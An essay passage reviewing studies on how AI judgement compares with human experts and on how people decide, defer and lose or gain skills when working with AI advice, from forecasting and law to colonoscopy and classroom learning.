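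The gap was smaller in a comparison that was fairer to doctors. Goh and colleagues (2024) scored the quality of diagnostic reasoning as well as the answers. Doctors without AI had a median score of 74%, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored hardly any better than those without it. Even in this study, the model received the information in writing. Somebody had already examined the patient, noticed what was odd and decided what to record, which is a large part of a doctor's judgement.

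### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments avoid one weakness of tests that use published cases. Nobody knows the answers when the contestants reply, so a model can't have picked them up in training. Contestants give probabilities for events such as an election result or a change in interest rates, and the organisers wait to see what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

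(p − o)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. The score punishes false confidence heavily, so a good forecaster has to know how much she doesn't know.

The usual human standard is the superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified by their exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with language models in a continuing test called ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. In the October 2025 results, adjusted for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. This gap is about the same as that between giving a 72% probability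 and a 68% probability to the outcome that occurs. The leading models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public.

The institute also extended the trend in the models' scores and projected that they would reach the superforecasters' level around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The projection doesn't show that the models have caught up, but the projected date has arrived, so the October 2025 gap is now a poor guide to who is ahead. The human score was also the median forecast of a group, which cancels out many individual errors, so a model that narrowly loses to the group may already beat many of its members.

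In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, a forecasting test is almost purely a test of prediction. A forecaster who correctly gives a 30% chance of drought has not decided whether the town should ban garden hoses. But good forecasting requires many of the qualities people admire in a sound judge, including a sense of which evidence matters and a willingness to change one's mind. There is now less reason to expect those qualities to remain beyond the reach of machines.

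### Which human advantages remain

Margondai and colleagues also list the areas where they think people still lead: completing long tasks with high reliability, handling new kinds of problems, knowing their own limits, learning from little data, and acting physically. Their survey dates from July 2026, but many of its scores come from 2023 to 2025, and they expected some scores to go out of date.

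On long tasks, they cite a simulated software company in which the best AI agents completed about 30% of the work unaided. They also cite a comparison on AI research tasks, in which agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but people scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Agents have since become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

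Half the time is a low standard, though. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

(1/2)^(t / H),

where *H* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. With an *H* of 16 hours, it would be 80% reliable on tasks of about five hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement. Margondai and colleagues themselves give a somewhat larger drop, with the 80% length about a quarter of the 50% length. The human advantage in long work has therefore shrunk a good deal where somebody can check the result and try again. Where a single failure is unacceptable, it may still be large.

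People's advantage over AI has shrunk fastest on new kinds of problem. Margondai and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which 62% of human attempts succeeded and leading AI systems scored under 5% when it came out in 2025. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goal the player must work out. People can solve all of them. The best AI score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It had also scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. The lower score is fairer for comparing models. Either score shows that AI can solve some unfamiliar problems, though small games with a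 definite goal are a narrow sample of them.

It is harder to assess how well people and models know their own limits. Margondai and colleagues report that models tend to state 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they are right, and that early results on Humanity's Last Exam showed confidence and accuracy more than 70 percentage points apart. Models have since improved greatly at the exam, and Anthropic gives a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Higher accuracy alone would shrink the gap, since a model that always states 90% confidence is off by 80 points if it gets 10% of the questions right, but by only 16 if it gets 74% right. That model still could not identify which of its answers were wrong, which a person relying on it needs to know. Margondai and colleagues believe that human experts are better at recognising the limits of their competence, but they cite no direct comparison. The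 forecasting results, which score both people and models on their stated probabilities, suggest a smaller human lead than the exam did.

The survey adds that a language model trained on new material tends to lose some of what it knew before. A new bank clerk who learns on Monday that a certain shop's payments always look suspicious will remember it on Friday, without forgetting how to open an account. Instead of training the model again, a bank can give it written notes to consult. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can now learn a good deal within a single task, but it does not measure whether they can keep what they learn over months of work.

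Humans' clearest remaining lead over machines is in physical action. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Most of these tasks involve little judgement, but some judgements depend on physical action. A doctor presses a patient's abdomen and watches his face, and a building inspector pushes a screwdriver into a beam to see whether it is rotten. Until machines can do such things reliably, people will at least collect part of the evidence, even if a machine then interprets it.

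### Questions without an answer key

Researchers need a standard for judgement before they can say that a machine judged better than a person. They can check diagnoses and forecasts against outcomes, and decisions in the Wyoming version of the car-accident case against a firm legal rule. They have neither standard for many of the decisions that people most want humans to keep making.

One substitute is expert opinion, but experts disagree. For *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark that draws on 340 law exams, three legal experts gave the same 50 answers marks out of ten. Their marks had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and differed by nearly two points on average. The researchers then compared the marks of a group of language models with those of each expert in turn, to see which came closer to the average of the other two experts. The models came closer on 34 to 37 of the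 50 answers, depending on the expert. They seem to be better markers than any of the experts, though part of their success may come from their number, because combining several markers smooths out their individual quirks and pulls the result towards the middle. Closeness to the average is also a poor measure of judgement when the marker who disagrees has spotted something the others missed.

Another substitute is a blind vote. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then compared answers without knowing who had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. They also marked the AI's answers as misleading or harmful far less often, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*. This is strong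 evidence about explaining contract law to students, where professors can recognize a good answer. It would be weaker evidence about a question the whole profession had wrong, because the voters would share the mistake.

In some cases human opinion is the standard. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, and researchers at Duke University have compared chatbots' answers to such questions with people's. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends. If "reasonable" means what ordinary people consider reasonable, a chatbot can match their answers but can't improve on them. If it means what people *ought* to consider reasonable, a survey of their opinions can't show which answers are correct.

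Other questions lack even this kind of standard. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that Rizner and a colleague ran at Filevine, a legal software company. They asked five AI systems whether a client should break a contract when he has a better offer and can fully compensate the other side. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with this, while others think it breaks a promise in a way that money can't repair. Every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001. But GPT-5 advised breaking it in 100% of cases, Gemini Pro in 71.3%, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9%. Like the two banks that agreed on the chance of fraud but not on how much annoying a customer mattered, the models differed in their values.

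The advice also changed with the wording of the request. When the researchers told the models to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often. GPT-5's advice did not change. It was equally consistent in the car-accident case, where a legal doctrine determined the correct answer, so it scored perfectly. Its consistency on whether to keep a promise shows only that it has a fixed answer, and repeating that answer would give a client who disagrees no new information.

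## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Hospitals that buy diagnostic software usually expect a doctor to read its suggestions and then decide. Tests that score doctors and software separately can't show how well doctors decide with the software's help. The doctors in the study by Goh and colleagues could use GPT-4, which was better at diagnosis than they were, but they gained almost nothing from it. Many experiments have since examined how people use a machine's advice and why good advice often fails to produce good decisions.

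### Pairs of people and machines up to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and an AI did separately and together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons. They looked for human-AI synergy, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

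On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. The AI therefore tended to help the person, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would usually have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. The AI was also right 73% of the time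 when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%.

In the hotel review experiment, if a person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will both be right about 40 out of 100 reviews and will disagree about 48. The AI will be right in 33 of those disagreements and the person in 15. She can match the AI's 73% by always accepting its answer. To beat it, she must decide more than 33 of the 48 correctly, which requires recognising when her own answer is one of the 15 correct ones. A joint score of 69% corresponds to deciding 29 of them correctly. Participants must have often accepted the AI's answer when they disagreed with it, since otherwise they would have stayed at 55%, but they also kept their own answer too often when it was wrong.

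Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust a machine's opinion on it. The rules of the experiments may also explain part of the pattern, because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A good birdwatcher who ignores the AI still scores 81%, which is higher than the AI's score, but someone who ignores it on hotel reviews scores 55%, which is 18 points below the AI's score.

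The kind of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and seemed to do better when it was to create something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and let the AI fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task and the person then chose between their answers. Someone drafting a letter with AI can also keep the good sentences and delete the bad ones, which isn't possible with a single verdict.

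These results describe older systems, mostly from before capable chatbots. They also leave out tasks that a person or a machine could not do at all without the other, where combining the two could help most. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or bank.

### Explanations and feedback

In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, it made no measurable difference whether the AI explained its reasons, which designers often hope will help people spot bad advice, or showed how confident it was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and noted that participants had little chance to learn how useful the explanations were. A typical participant came for one session, worked through about 30 cases without practice, and never found out the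 right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

When people received explanations but no such feedback, the combinations did clearly worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.31). When they received both, the combinations tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the range of plausible values included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

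Explanations and feedback on outcomes might work together because feedback can help people judge the explanations. Suppose an AI recommends a loan "because of the applicant's high monthly income". A loan officer who later sees which borrowers defaulted may learn that this reason is misleading for seasonal workers, who earn well in July and nothing in January. If she never sees the defaults, she can judge only that the reason sounds sensible.

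This evidence is only suggestive. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so Berger and colleagues had to compare different studies. Only 24 comparisons involved both feedback and explanations. Feedback is also hard to get in many jobs. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, and a judge may not learn for years whether a sentence did any good.

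### Newer models

Combining people's answers with those of a recent AI model barely improved on the model alone in one study. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and more than 420 online participants on general knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and lie detection. The model got 68.9% of the questions right, and the participants' majority answers got 49.9%. A computer program that chose between the two answers to each question, based on how confident the model and the people were, got 69.3%. The program could have scored higher, because the people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. But it couldn't identify those questions, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

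Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed participants its two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions and showed no reliable improvement at catching wrong ones.

Later in the year, an overlapping team ran a larger test, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). It used 3,957 questions related to supervising AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. The team recruited 416 paid raters and took the most common answer of three raters for each question. Without help, the raters got 62.5% right, close to the 65.3% of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They were right on 12.7% of the questions while Sonnet was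 wrong, so anyone who always knew whether to believe the raters or Sonnet would have scored 78%. The mistakes of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other than with the raters' mistakes. This supports the argument that minds formed under different limits make different mistakes, and it suggests that a person can be a more useful second opinion than another AI. People would probably provide useful corrections on a smaller share of everyday tasks, though, because Shi and colleagues chose questions that models find hard.

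Once the raters saw suggestions from an AI, they corrected fewer of its mistakes. One group saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On questions that it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Since Sonnet was right about 65% of the time, the two effects nearly cancel:

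0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points.

The raters' overall score slipped only from 62.5% to 61.7%, but they corrected little more than half as many of Sonnet's mistakes as before. Correcting mistakes was the reason for employing them, and the overall score barely reflected the drop. Raters who worked through smaller sub-questions with Gemini showed the same pattern, though their overall score rose to 64.5%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the advice caused the changes.

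One remedy might be to collect people's opinions before they see the AI's. This preserves the differences between the two, but someone or something must still choose when they conflict. Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups that make this choice automatically. Even when they counted only each set-up's best method of choosing, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

### When the AI is secretly wrong

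Ordinary tests can't easily show how far people depend on an AI, because the questions it gets wrong may also be hard for people. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, solved this by controlling the AI's mistakes. They used short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, people might be told that a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and that the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, then asked the price of the pen. Most people first think it is $1, but then the notebook would cost $11 and the total would be $12. The correct answer is 50 cents.

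In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the others were free to consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short justification. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the AI got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

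Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem. Their three experiments and a small online replication covered 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a puzzle. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73% of the time.

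That figure overstates how well the experiments can detect surrender. Shaw and Nave saw people's answers but not their thinking, so someone who checked the justification carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered. People probably also consulted the AI most when they were stuck and had little basis for rejecting its answer. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is stronger evidence. The experiments randomised who had access to the AI and when it was wrong, so some people must have got puzzles wrong that they would have solved by themselves.

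The same figures also contain some good news for the AI's users. If it is right in a share *q* of cases, people with access to it can expect to score

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q).

At *q* = 0.5 this comes to about 51%, still better than working alone, and the break-even point is about *q* = 0.36. If people behaved the same way, an assistant could be wrong more often than right and still improve their results on average, because those who couldn't solve a puzzle anyway did no worse by copying a wrong answer.

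People who often follow advice are therefore not necessarily foolish. A better test is whether they follow good advice more often than bad, and the results of the three experiments differ a great deal on this. The percentages below refer to puzzles on which people consulted the AI.

| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
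| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but there is no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Reward and feedback made them much better at judging the advice. People in this condition earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without reward or feedback, and also accepted more of its correct ones.

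They still did worse when the AI was wrong than people did without it. They got 45.5% of those puzzles right, while people with the same reward and feedback got 64.2% right on puzzles without AI. Shaw and Nave never tested the money and the feedback separately, so we can't tell from their experiment which of the two made people more careful.

### Answering without knowing

Shaw and Nave marked their participants' answers only right or wrong, but sometimes the right response to a question is to admit that one doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) therefore ran five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, to test whether AI advice makes people admit this less often. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants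 could decline to answer any of them. Few people remember such details and few texts mention them, so the model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later version, the advice appeared on the screen whether or not people asked for it, as AI summaries now do in search engines, and the rates were 35% without AI and 1% with it. Across the experiments in which no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people's average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with AI.

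Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was bad. But whether it is sensible to trust an adviser depends on what people have reason to believe, and the participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. The researchers also tried the questions on stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to such models could reasonably have expected help. Still, the number of correct answers fell, which shows that people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

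Financial incentives helped only a little. In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile on average if their chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI put their confidence at about 74, so answering made sense to them. But they were overconfident, since only 17% of their answers were correct. On the average figures, a person with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and a person without it about 8 cents.

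When the experimenters reminded people of the payments before every question, the share who declined rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. People also asked the AI for advice less often and were right more often. But they never learned during the experiment whether their answers were correct, and their behaviour changed far less than that of Shaw and Nave's participants, who received both money and feedback. This suggests that feedback caused much of the change in the earlier study. The comparison is loose, however, because people can check their answer to a puzzle by doing the sum, but they can't work out the colour of a uniform they don't remember.

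### Ignoring advice that is good

Psychologists identified automation bias long before chatbots. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. In a breast-screening study cited by Margondai and colleagues, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience made the drop smaller but did not prevent it. Older research discussed by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people rely on automation less blindly when they have to account for their accuracy.

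In other experiments, people relied on AI too little. Margondai and colleagues report that participants in a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave the AI too little weight when it was right. People also underweight advice from one another. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, when moving halfway would be more accurate.

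The two faults can come from the same habit. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a shadow is cancer, and the AI says 80%. If she always moves a third of the way toward the AI's estimate, she ends up at 40%. That gives the AI too little weight if the patient has cancer and too much if the patient is healthy, in which case she may order a needless biopsy. Advising her to trust the AI more, or less, would only replace one kind of mistake with the other, because she can't tell which kind of case she is looking at.

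People often stop using an algorithm after they have seen it make a mistake, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called *algorithm aversion*. If a sales forecaster is wrong 30% of the time and her software 10%, she triples her errors by giving up on the software after one bad forecast. Yet Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. Shaw and Nave mention both findings and add that the second comes from structured tasks.

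The experiments suggest that which tendency appears depends partly on how strong a person's own opinion is. A specialist who has already read the scan has an opinion to weigh against the AI's answer, while most people asked about a cartoon turtle's colour do not. Still, Dratsch and colleagues' results show that expertise is only a partial protection. Seeing the machine fail also seems to matter, since Dietvorst and colleagues describe aversion as setting in after people see an error. The participants in the film experiments never found out that the AI was wrong, so they had no reason to turn against it.

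Seeing errors does not always lead to aversion, however. Shaw and Nave's participants who received feedback saw the AI fail repeatedly, but they became more selective about its advice instead of giving it up, most likely because they could check its answers. A person who can test each piece of advice can respond to an error by testing the next piece. A forecaster can't test next month's sales figure in advance, so after a bad forecast she can only adjust how much she trusts the software overall. This explanation draws on experiments that used different tasks and machines, so testing it properly would mean varying both the feedback and the ease of checking within one experiment.

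### Telling deference from surrender

Shaw and Nave don't regard surrender as irrational in itself. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says that "it makes sense to surrender" when the AI is right, which it often is, because people then get more done. He also expects people to lose some of their capacity to judge if they let everything pass through their minds with little processing, but single-session experiments can't test that.

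The better the AI, the stronger the case for deferring to it. Suppose software is right in 98 of 100 cases, and a reviewer overrules it in 10 of the 100 on hunches unrelated to its errors. On average she will overturn 9.8 correct answers and fix 0.2 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 98% to about 88%. Overruling the software rarely would be sensible here. But good software can also make people careless. Margondai and colleagues report an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

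People also carry trust from one task to another. In the same interview, Shaw describes how someone might start by letting AI write code, see that it does this well, and gradually come to rely on it for questions about mental health, where it may be much less reliable and its mistakes are harder to notice. Each step seems reasonable to the person taking it, but their evidence about the AI still comes from coding.

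People also can't safely judge AI advice by how convincing it sounds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Marcoccia and colleagues point to earlier studies in which language models were persuasive even when they spread false information, so feeling convinced by an AI is weak evidence that its answer is right.

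An organisation that wants to know whether its staff are deferring or surrendering can use Shaw and Nave's method. A bank could mix some recommendations it knows to be wrong with the software's real ones, with safeguards so that no customer is harmed, and compare how often its staff approve each kind. If they approve 99% of the good recommendations and 40% of the bad ones, they are relying on the software heavily and sensibly. If they approve 97% of the bad ones as well, their review adds almost nothing, however accurate the software is.

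## Studies of whether people keep their skills

Bank staff who approve a bad recommendation without reading it may still be able to judge it, and a bonus or a warning might get them to start reading. After five years of letting the software decide, they may have lost that ability. They would still have the authority to overrule the software, but they could only guess when to use it. Deskilling, or losing an ability because a machine now does the task, could therefore deprive people of effective influence even if no law or manager took it away.

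In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the rare, hard cases but takes away the ordinary ones that kept them in practice. Suppose a fraud analyst used to decide 40 payments a day, two of them difficult, and software now settles the other 38. She now handles only the cases that need the most skill, with a twentieth of the practice. Research on pilots provides some evidence for this. According to Margondai and colleagues, it found that cockpit automation weakened pilots' ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next more than it weakened their handling of the controls.

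### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics installed AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off by date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were veterans, with nearly 28 years of experience on average.

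The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but critics object that the two groups of patients were different. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone would explain the whole drop only if the share of older patients had fallen by about 29 percentage points, which is unlikely when the median moved by three years. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, so this difference would tend to raise detection.

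The analysis could not adjust for everything. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations nearly doubled. The clinics' records lacked the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases and did not include how long each doctor spent looking.

The results from days when the AI was on also suggest that the patients had changed. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before the clinics had any AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Deskilling could explain it only if the doctors had become worse even with the software marking growths for them. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the six-point drop would not reflect a loss of skill.

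Another objection, from Margondai and colleagues, is that the study's secondary outcomes are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The first figure is weak support for the objection, because it is a fall of about 20%, much the same proportion as in the main result. The figure for advanced adenomas is a better reason for doubt, though a less attentive doctor might still notice those. With only 19 doctors, a few people's bad months could also move the average. Detection fell most at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if their rates that autumn had been high by chance.

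Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time to lose skills built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when working without AI. Such a lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) instead describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does well and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. However, the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell, so if the drop was real, that much practice did not prevent it.

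In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as a source of hypotheses and call for proper trials. Another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, suggests the opposite of their findings. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls its results "a reassuring signal".

### Practising with the answers at hand

The Polish doctors had learned their skills before they had AI, but people who rely on AI from the start may never learn theirs. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) says medical educators now call this risk "never-skilling". Learning is also easier to study than forgetting, because researchers can randomly give some learners AI and then test everyone without it.

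Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, report an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with their textbooks and notes, some with a version of GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but not solutions. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan's (2026) review of such experiments, the ordinary version raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, but its users then did 17% worse than the textbook group in an exam without AI. The tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users' exam results did not differ detectably from those of the textbook group.

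Holding back the answers therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm. But the tutor's users gained no detectable advantage in the exam, even though they had more than doubled their practice scores. A teacher who saw only the practice problems would have thought both AI groups were far ahead of the rest.

Professional programmers also learned less with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a library (a package of ready-made code) none of them had used before. Half could consult GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used it scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (they report 17%). They were also not reliably faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions.

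The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding what is wrong with a piece of code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably how they learned. They would also need debugging skills to check code written by AI. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which require even less of the user than a chatbot does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

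How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Four programmers who let it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Two others also let it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny and their members chose their own approach, so the results don't show that anyone can use AI safely by asking for explanations. People who learn well may also be the ones who ask good questions.

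A larger experiment shows that such comparisons can mislead. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In their second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, the AI group solved 71% of those last problems and the control group 77%. Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people who had access to the AI and said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the control group, which had also worked without AI. The AI can hardly have caused that difference. People who turn down help must differ from the average in ability or determination, even though an easy test at the start hadn't revealed it. People who ask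 for hints could differ in the same way.

The randomised part of the experiment is more reliable, but 15 minutes is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. The control group had simply practised more. Some AI users may also have lost motivation. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group, but in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so giving up didn't reduce their pay. An employee who has to answer for her decisions would have more reason to persist.

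AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and the gain was still there a week later. Fan reports that the gain went mostly to students who had asked the AI to explain ideas, though these students, too, had chosen for themselves how to use it. The results may differ from those of the fractions experiment partly because a clear explanation can teach someone facts about a new topic, while skill at fractions comes mainly from practice.

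Few studies have followed learners for longer. In one by Barcaui (2025), which Fan also reviews, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county. Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Their scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 24% and 18% respectively, though the full loss took about two years to appear. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users lost little.

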